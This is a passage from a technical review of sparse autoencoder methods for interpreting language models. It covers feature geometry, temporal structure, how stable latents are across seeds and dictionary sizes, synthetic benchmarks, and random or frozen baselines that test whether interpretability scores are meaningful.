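which is exactly right. The feature itself supplies a sixth of the answer, and its overlaps with the other eleven supply the rest. The usual account of superposition treats such overlaps as noise.

In a test with twelve artificial features, the circle depended on the network having few hidden dimensions. Networks with a ReLU formed it when they had fewer than six. With six to ten, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own perpendicular direction.

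If this explanation holds for language models, a latent for each month would be a correct description, and the circle would describe how the latents' directions are arranged. Engels and colleagues' edits show that Mistral uses the plane, but they don't rule out this explanation, because a model that read seven overlapping weekday directions from the plane would also respond to them. Their better evidence for a continuous feature is that phrases such as "very early on Monday" lie between Sunday and Monday on the circle.

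Co-occurrence explains the counting curve less naturally, because each token has only one character count, so counts of 41 and 42 never occur together. Prieto and colleagues allow for such cases with a separate category for features that encode a value instead of the presence of something. The lack of dimensions still matters, though. Gurnee and colleagues show that a similar rippled curve appears when many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. They consider the separate latents and the curve both valid descriptions of the same thing, but find the curve much simpler.

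Even if separate features are the right units, a plain list of them omits how they are grouped. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of five features, rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, stored in three dimensions. Current methods would return five vectors without showing that the first three belong to one game and the last two to another.

### Each token on its own

Text also has structure that runs from one token to the next, and standard training ignores it. The loss adds up a reconstruction error and a penalty for each token, and no term links one token with another. Lubana and colleagues work out what this means in their Bayesian reading of the loss. For a passage of T tokens, the prior is

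P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

with the same P at every position. Before it sees any data, the method therefore expects the latents active on one token to reveal nothing about the next. It also expects activations to need about as many latents at the end of a passage as at the beginning.

Activations in two language models fit neither expectation. A weighted sum of the activations at 500 earlier tokens in the same text explained up to 80% of an activation's variance, while 500 random directions in a layer 4,096 numbers wide would explain about 12%. The estimated number of dimensions that activations vary in at each position rose steadily through the text, but it stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't change over time.

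Data can override a prior, though. A latent for French can be active on every token of a French passage. The practical weakness is that training does not reward this consistency across tokens.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part, both built from the same dictionary. An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder encodes what remains. The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part. The method replaces one assumption with another, that the new parts are independent from token to token. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong too, and that using a single attention layer may limit which links the method can find.

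On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 0.73 of the variance on stories, against 0.72 for BatchTopK, and the two matched on web text (0.79) and code (0.75). The researchers also separated the slow changes in the activations from the fast ones and measured how similar each was to the latent values, with 1 as the highest possible score. The method's predictable part scored 0.75 on the slow changes, while ordinary autoencoders scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Ordinary autoencoders scored higher on the fast changes, at 0.54.

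The predictable part also grouped a story's tokens by event, and it changed smoothly over conversations where ordinary latent values changed abruptly. Some of this smoothness comes from the design, since the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens and can use any number of latents.

An editing experiment is harder to explain that way. A model read a long random walk over a small network of words and picked up from the text alone which words were neighbours. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the last word's predictable part with another word's. The model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours for only four of nine words, but the same edit with ordinary latents didn't work. In a late layer of a Llama model, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction, so the method may suit middle layers best.

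### Lost or scattered

In the curves researchers have studied closely, the structure is mostly scattered across latents. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, T-Tech projected the average activation for each position onto the space spanned by the selected latents' directions and nearly recovered the original curve. The match was looser in GPT-2, which is also poor at predicting line breaks. Bhalla and colleagues found that latent values along any one shape matched strongly between different autoencoders, even though individual directions matched weakly.

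The recovered pieces can even be more useful than a direct fit. Engels and colleagues fitted one weekday circle to labelled prompts at layer 8 of Mistral and another within the plane they had found by grouping latents. Edits with the first circle worked slightly better at layer 8. But when they reused both circles at layer 6, edits with the first left the model about evenly split between the old and new answers, while edits with the second still made the new answer clearly more likely.

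Finding the pieces takes extra work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking without latents and made little progress, partly because they didn't know to separate the character count from the line width. Looking at the latents helped them identify the right quantities. But they then found dozens of latents that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on text with controlled line lengths. They could run this test because they could already measure the quantity in question. For a concept that nobody knows how to vary, regrouping latents is the main option so far, and it can't recover anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

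Sparse autoencoders do less well with features that unfold over time. Ordinary latents retain some of the slow structure (scores of 0.35 to 0.37), and in the random-walk experiment they only partly reproduced the layout of the words. Temporal Feature Analysis explained no more variance overall, so most of the difference probably lies in how the latents divide up the information. But the failed edits suggest that a researcher can't easily reconstruct this structure from ordinary latents.

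## Whether the same features return with another size, seed or training set

A feature belongs to the network, so it shouldn't depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features by training a second autoencoder on the same layer with a different random seed, dictionary size or training set, and checking which latents return.

A latent can return in another autoencoder without being a feature of the model, because the autoencoders share a loss and a type of encoder and may make the same mistakes. Absorption, for example, lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed. Wang and colleagues' results on artificial data suggest that these shared errors can be large. Ordinary autoencoders trained from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other, but only 0.48 to the true directions. If their errors were unrelated, their similarity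 to each other would be closer to 0.48 × 0.48, or 0.23.

Autoencoders can also learn similar latents because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope. They think this explains why other researchers had found matching latents in neighbouring layers.

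### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,072 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

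With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. This share fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and had a similarity of only 0.10 to the latent it was paired with in another dictionary. A single training run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want.

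In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and compared only their decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it was still 8% after 10 billion tokens.

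Stability is a poor guide to the best settings. In ReLU autoencoders with a similar L0, 81% of latents were stable, but these autoencoders explained 0.83 of the variance instead of 0.89. Among the TopK autoencoders, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% as k, which sets their L0, rose from 32 to 80. Choosing L0 for stability would therefore favor low values, but an L0 that is too low can make latents mix features.

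Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were also active on fewer tokens, 0.18% on average compared with 0.44%. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide up the same region of activation space differently.

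This effect also appeared in a test with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 returned in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 returned only about 25% of the time. A curved feature could cause the same problem. For example, four latents can divide the circle of months into seasons from any starting point, so different runs may divide it differently. But in GPT-2 the shared region is broad, with an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's width, so agreement on it is weak evidence about individual features.

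When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. The agreement between autoencoders therefore depends on something the network learned. The autoencoders could still share errors in how they describe what it learned.

### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a complete list of atomic features. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small and compared them using a method they call stitching.

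Stitching copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, stitching replaces the small dictionary's similar latents with the larger dictionary's versions.

Leask and colleagues had too many combinations to test them all, so they treated a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.3. The researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages by adding new latents and swapping the rest, and each stage reduced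 the error on average. This is strong evidence that the small dictionaries were incomplete.

They also argue that the latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours a latent for "blue square" once the dictionary is large enough to include it.

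Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It split the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

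The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Like the first, it is also designed to produce sparse sums, so its list of parts doesn't establish that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from them. The better evidence is that the parts closely resembled latents that smaller dictionaries had learned directly from activations. Many latents in the large dictionary do seem to combine broader ones. However, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents. Combinations are most useful when the number of active latents is limited, so the result may depend on L0 as well as on size.

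### What survives as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues looked for latents that persist as the dictionary grows. They used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million of these vectors, repeatedly doubling the dictionary from 512 latents to 131,072 and raising k from 32 to 128. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a latent whose direction matched it with a similarity of at least 0.7.

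| Latents | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) | Matched with another seed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through a 32-fold increase in dictionary size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a growing dictionary keeps replacing its latents with narrower ones. The figure depends partly on k, since raising k to 128 in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lowered persistence to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

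The seed results are fairly close to those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that 42% of latents matched in dictionaries of 32,768 under a stricter matching rule. The papers differ more over how to interpret the unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of what the network really uses. Peng and colleagues attribute the unmatched latents to the dictionaries' limited size.

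They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two dictionaries for the same embedding model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Principal components are an easy baseline to exceed, though, because they can change direction freely when several of them account for similar amounts of variance.

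More common latents were more likely to match. When one matched and one unmatched latent are picked at random from a dictionary trained on one collection, the matched one is more common 84 to 93% of the time, with each latent's frequency measured in whichever of the two collections it is rarer in. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that rare latents get fewer training examples, so their directions would probably vary more even if atomic features didn't exist.

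### Why a lost parent can return

The guarantee for small dictionaries doesn't apply when one feature implies another, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for hierarchies. Features come in families of one parent and two children. Each input contains a fixed number of families, and each family contributes its parent and exactly one child. Both children must occur often enough, different families must sometimes occur apart, and the strengths must vary enough that none determines another. If the parent of family i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs, a well-trained dictionary of m latents recovers the whole family when

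pᵢ ≥ C · T(m/3),

with m/3 rounded down. T is the same sum as in the earlier guarantee, now taken over families. The size is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

As in the earlier proof, intersecting planes identify the parent, whose direction is the line shared by its planes with the two children. A child's direction is less certain. If the parent has strength z₁ and direction a₁, and the child has z₂ and a₂, then for any λ

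z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

When λ is positive, both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. The theorem therefore guarantees when each latent is active but does not determine every latent's direction.

Two of the theorem's assumptions prevent absorption. First, the strengths of the parent and child features vary separately, so one merged latent can't reproduce both. Second, the number of active latents is capped, with no reward for using fewer.

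Peng and colleagues use the theorem to explain feature splitting. If a dictionary has room for only one latent for pets, that latent will be active for all of them. With room for two, the best choice may be one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so that no latent is active for every pet. With room for three, the dictionary can represent pets, dogs and cats separately, so a latent for all pets returns.

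They found this pattern for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the best latent for "begins with a".

| Latents | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the parent latent, and each one's direction included some of the parent's. The child latents' directions became less similar in the larger dictionaries, where the median similarity between latents for two-letter prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072.

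But k also quadrupled between the second and third rows. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at every size they retested, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, researchers may be able to recover a lost parent feature without training a much larger dictionary.

Large dictionaries also did best when Peng and colleagues tested word prefixes, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological classification. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For cities, however, the texts had to ask which country or continent the city was in, because no dictionary reliably identified the continent without the question.

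### A latent for every ray of data

Dorrell predicts a very different outcome as the number of latents grows. Suppose two latents reconstruct an activation as z₁w₁ + z₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ have length one. The L1 penalty is z₁ + z₂. A single latent pointing in the direction of the reconstruction could produce it with a value equal to its length, which is less than z₁ + z₂ unless w₁ and w₂ are the same. If latents are plentiful, replacing the pair with this single latent therefore always lowers the loss.

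The process ends when every ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a straight line outwards from the decoder's offset, and all activations along it can share one latent. Activations close enough to the offset need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged as a cross in a plane, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

This kind of splitting can happen without a hierarchy. For example, a model might store ten independent attributes with three possible values each, with every value at strength 1 along its own perpendicular direction. A dictionary with one latent per value needs 30 latents and describes every input with a penalty of 10. A dictionary with one latent per combination of values needs 59,049 latents but lowers the penalty to √10, or about 3.2.

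Peng and Dorrell reach different conclusions because they start from different premises.

| | Peng and colleagues | Dorrell |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | a finite set of features | none assumed |
| Sparsity | a fixed limit on active latents | an L1 penalty on every value |
| Nearly parallel latents | excluded | allowed |
| Dictionary size | smaller than the set of features | up to one latent for each ray |

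The two results are therefore compatible. In a dictionary with a latent for every ray, neighbouring latents can be almost parallel, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. Peng and colleagues exclude such dictionaries by requiring that combinations of a few directions never nearly cancel, a restriction that an ordinary autoencoder doesn't have.

The accounts would differ most clearly in their predictions for a dictionary larger than the supposed set of features. If the set is finite, the extra latents have nothing new to represent, so they must go unused or duplicate others, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Under Dorrell's account, further splitting would keep lowering the loss.

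The dictionaries so far are too small to settle whether the set of features is finite. Peng and colleagues' largest has about one latent for every 685 texts, far fewer than one for each ray. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, the error was still falling as the dictionary grew from 49,152 to 98,304 latents. Both results are consistent with either a very large finite set of features or no finite set.

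At the sizes people train, the evidence favours Peng and colleagues' prediction that common latents survive, at least when k is large enough. Dorrell's limit concerns very wide dictionaries, a setting Dorrell calls unrealistic, and shouldn't be read as a description of the dictionaries tested here. But the disappearance of the dip at k = 128 supports Dorrell's broader point that requiring sparsity causes splitting. The type of autoencoder also matters. Peng and colleagues used TopK with a rising k, which is close to their premises, while Leask and colleagues used a fixed sparsity penalty, which is closer to Dorrell's.

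Dorrell's limit also gives more reason to worry that seeds agree because they share a bias. In a wide enough dictionary, training has no suboptimal local minima, so different seeds could all learn one latent for each ray. They would then agree perfectly even if the network had no atomic features.

### What a similarity of 0.7 can hide

A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident. But the threshold is loose enough to match latents that mean different things. If the parent "dog" and its child "labrador" have perpendicular directions, the direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.707 to each, so a latent for "labrador" alone would match one that combines the two.

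A latent can also keep its direction while the inputs that activate it change. The latent for "begins with a" in the 2,048-latent dictionary has a similarity of about 0.9 to its counterpart in the 131,072-latent dictionary, even though it misses most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated their test by correlating latent values instead of comparing directions. At 4,096 latents, 59.7% persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so loose matching doesn't explain most of the result.

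The right threshold may vary between models. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold lowered the stable share for every type of autoencoder but left their ranking unchanged. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also testing whether removing each of two matched latents has the same effect on the network's output, which comes closer to measuring whether they have the same function.

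Peng and colleagues' results on size and training data also come only from embedding models. Each vector summarises a whole text, so broad topics and their subtopics may be unusually easy to find. A language model's residual stream also carries the information needed to predict the next token, and they suggest testing residual streams next. Their comparison of the two embedding models gives a first indication of how far the agreement extends beyond one network. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest dictionaries (roughly 8%) had a counterpart in the other model whose values correlated at 0.7 or more.

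## Tests against known features and random baselines

Dictionaries can agree because they share the same errors, so agreement alone can't establish that latents match features. Some researchers avoid this problem by training autoencoders on activations whose features they already know. Others check whether an autoencoder still scores well when the network is untrained, or when part of the autoencoder is kept random.

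### Artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so neither a small dictionary nor a wrong L0 could explain a failure. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's direction was above 0.8.

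When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, yet these three types explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, though probably only just enough. A common rule of thumb is that finding k active features among N takes about k ln(N/k) dimensions, which here is 20 × ln 160, or about 100. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it limits the number of latents on every activation, which gives training fewer other ways to reconstruct the data.

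In a more realistic version, the most common features were present on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A short calculation shows how so few features can explain so much. The frequencies spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common share q of the features accounts for a share

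1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all the occasions on which any feature is present. For the most common 7 to 9% of features, that is 50 to 59%. For the most common 43%, it is almost 99%. The same explained variance can therefore come from a dictionary that covers about half of what occurs in the activations or from one that covers nearly all of it.

These features occurred independently, which makes the test easier than one on real text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added correlations and hierarchies. It placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Two-thirds of the features belonged to trees, in which a child feature could occur only with its parent and never with a sibling. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model's dictionary always has fewer latents than the model has features.

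Each latent's score measured how well its activity matched that of the feature nearest to it in direction. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders scored best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the most common features.

Matching pursuit, by contrast, explained the most variance, but its latents matched the features badly. This type picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, which makes it more expressive than an encoder with one linear map. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the other types explained less of the variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more while its latents got worse. They attribute this to matching pursuit using accidental overlaps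 between directions to reduce its error. This is good evidence that a more expressive method can improve its reconstructions while recovering the features less accurately.

The ranking of the other types is much less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark and measured the average similarity between each feature and the nearest latent. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka scored lowest, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, found Matryoshka best. The two groups used different measures and training settings, so it's hard to say from artificial data which type to use on a language model.

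Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the autoencoders are the problem, not the linear representation hypothesis, which holds in their data by construction. Their results show that autoencoders can fail even when every feature is a linear direction. But the hypothesis could still be false for language models, and autoencoder failures there could have both causes.

### Known properties in board games

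Board games offered an early compromise between artificial data and ordinary text. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two small models, one for chess and one for Othello. The chess model was trained only on lists of moves, but it predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work with probes had found the positions of the pieces in its activations.

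The researchers could therefore list properties that a good dictionary ought to contain, such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares gave 768 properties for chess, and two colours of disc gave 128 for Othello. They called their main score coverage. For a set G of properties, it takes the latent that best detects each property and averages the results:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F1(latent i, property g).

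A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces, including a knight on f3, would score poorly here because it misses boards that have the knight on f3 but not the rest of the arrangement. A second score gives credit for such latents. It measures how well the latents that are at least 95% precise about some property in 1,000 games can be used to rebuild the boards in another 1,000.

Some latents detected a single piece on a single square. Others were more abstract, such as one that was active whenever a rook threatened a queen, anywhere on the board. A latent probably couldn't do this by tracking individual tokens. Many latents, however, tracked surface details of the text.

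Karvonen and colleagues warn that both scores depend on what researchers expect to find. For instance, the Othello model distinguishes the discs of the player to move from the opponent's, so a dictionary that captured this distinction perfectly could still score badly if researchers tested it against a list of black and white discs.

### Language models with random weights

Nobody has a list of the right properties for ordinary text, so researchers rely heavily on automatic interpretability scores. A high score means that a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent will be active in new text. It doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the network has learned.

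To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
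- the same replacement, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place.

In a control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively lower. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also mostly closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

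The example latents from the random models respond mostly to single words. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". Such latents are easy to describe, and they are unsurprising because a random network still computes similar activations each time the same word appears, and any particular word is rare. In the simplest case, the input is Dz, where z is sparse, and a random matrix W turns it into (WD)z, which has the same sparse values along different directions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a ReLU also kept this sparse structure and may even have strengthened it. They leave open whether keeping or strengthening it matters more in a full language model.

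A random network's activations contain the identity of the word, and a latent for "papers" describes that correctly, so these latents aren't really false discoveries. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that a high score means the network has learned something.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy is

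−Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ,

which is 0 for a latent that is active on one token and about 1.4 for one that is equally active on four. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Trained models also had some latents that were active on many different tokens and were still easy to describe. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control had consistently high entropy and descriptions that predicted almost nothing.

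Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that autoencoders extracted far more of the board from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suspect that language is unusual because its words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare. Comparing seeds also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretability score can fail to show what more autoencoders learn from a trained model than from a random one.

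### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, in three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and the encoder learns as usual.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder's directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
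- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, a latent's direction can move but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.

If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the network's features, the fully trained version should do much better than the random baselines. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160.

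| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing scores are the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latents to detect a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, swaps latent values between two inputs to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

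The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, and that passing the standard tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The conclusion about the tests is mostly right, but "match" is too strong, because no single restricted version comes close to the fully trained one on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing but is well behind on probing with five latents. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 statistical comparisons for each test, across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder. Even with only three runs each, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance,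 in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction 37 degrees from its start can be written as

0.8r + 0.6v,

where r is the random start and v is any perpendicular direction that training selects. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within 37 degrees of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The soft-frozen latents therefore can't recover features by the standard of the artificial test. But training can still give a latent a similarity of about 0.6 to any feature. When many latents are active, their learned parts can add up while their random parts, which point in unrelated directions, partly cancel.

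Tighter limits support this reading. When the directions could turn by only 18 degrees, the autoencoder still explained 0.69 of the variance, compared with 0.43 when the same kind of random directions couldn't move at all. A small learned tilt evidently improves reconstruction a lot. It may also account for much of the reconstruction quality in ordinary training, since one ordinary autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still near their random starts. Korznikov and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

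A frozen decoder is also a flawed baseline for interpretability and probing. Both scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. A latent could therefore score well by detecting a real feature, even if it added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for these two scores, and the gap between it and full training is wider. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

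The editing results from other layers provide little evidence either way, because the scores are close to what an edit that changed nothing would get. Such an edit would average about 0.5, since it would fail on the intended fact and preserve all the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the restricted ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, the fully trained ones scored 0.53 and the restricted ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

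### What a random dictionary gets for free

Even so, a decoder with random directions explains more than half the variance. Much of that comes from having so many directions to choose from.

Take any activation in d dimensions. Its squared similarity to a random direction is 1/d on average. But an autoencoder with an L0 of 160 can use the 160 directions that fit best. Out of 73,728, these have an average squared similarity of about 10/d. Gemma-2-2B has d = 2,304, so the total is

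s = 160 × 10 / 2,304 ≈ 0.69.

Each of these directions also has a part perpendicular to the activation, which adds noise to the reconstruction. If the latent values are proportional to the similarities, with the best overall scale, the share explained is

s / (1 + s) ≈ 0.41.

This holds for any activation, whatever the network represents. The measured values for directions drawn evenly from the whole space were 0.43 for BatchTopK and 0.46 for JumpReLU. The same formula predicts 0.30 for the Llama-3-8B dictionaries, where the measured values were 0.27 and 0.29. The table's 0.57 comes from random directions that followed the overall spread of Gemma's activations, which gave them an advantage over evenly drawn directions.

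A wide dictionary has a similar advantage in the other tests. The probing test uses labels to pick the most relevant latents for each concept, and with tens of thousands to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance. The editing test also uses labels, to train a mask that selects which latents to exchange. Both scores therefore depend partly on whether a search guided by labels can find something useful in the dictionary, which it often can when the dictionary is large and random.

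The fully trained autoencoder leaves only 0.15 of the variance unexplained, compared with about 0.59 for the purely random choice in the calculation, so it has learned a good deal about where the activations lie. But the artificial data showed that an autoencoder can learn this and still miss most of the features.

### How much the scores can distinguish

A noisy test may fail to separate two autoencoders that differ. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, which includes the probing and editing tests above. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds. For probing with one latent, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is only 0.03, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged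 three runs, which reduces noise. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and can detect a difference of 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison.

Chanin also checked several scores against the known features, using 35 autoencoders trained on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*. Probing did fairly well for concepts made from combinations of features, where its rank correlation with true recovery was above 0.8 when the classifier used 16 latents. For single features, though, the probing score stops rising beyond a certain point even if recovery improves. Almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

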